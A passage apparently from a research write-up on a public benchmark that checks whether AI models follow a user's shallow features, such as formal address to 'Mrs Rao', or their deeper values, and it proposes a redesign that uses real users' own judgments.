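Other researchers could test this because the dataset is public. With equal sampling, each feature pair would have about 600 test questions, enough to detect large differences, though the questions would come from only about 20 combinations of values and fields. If models followed formal address unusually often, they may have treated it as a sign of respect, or "Mrs Rao" may simply be easier to notice in a description than concern for distributive justice. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare formal address with an equally noticeable feature that doesn't signal respect.

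A new version of the benchmark could use real users instead of fictional ones. Each user would answer the five questions about each feature, and the researchers would use only the features that this user regards as a matter of taste. Formal address would then be a shallow feature in the trials of someone who likes it out of habit, but not in Mrs Rao's. The researchers could also ask each user the swapped questions. They would then know the right prediction for that user and wouldn't have to assume that the value should take priority.
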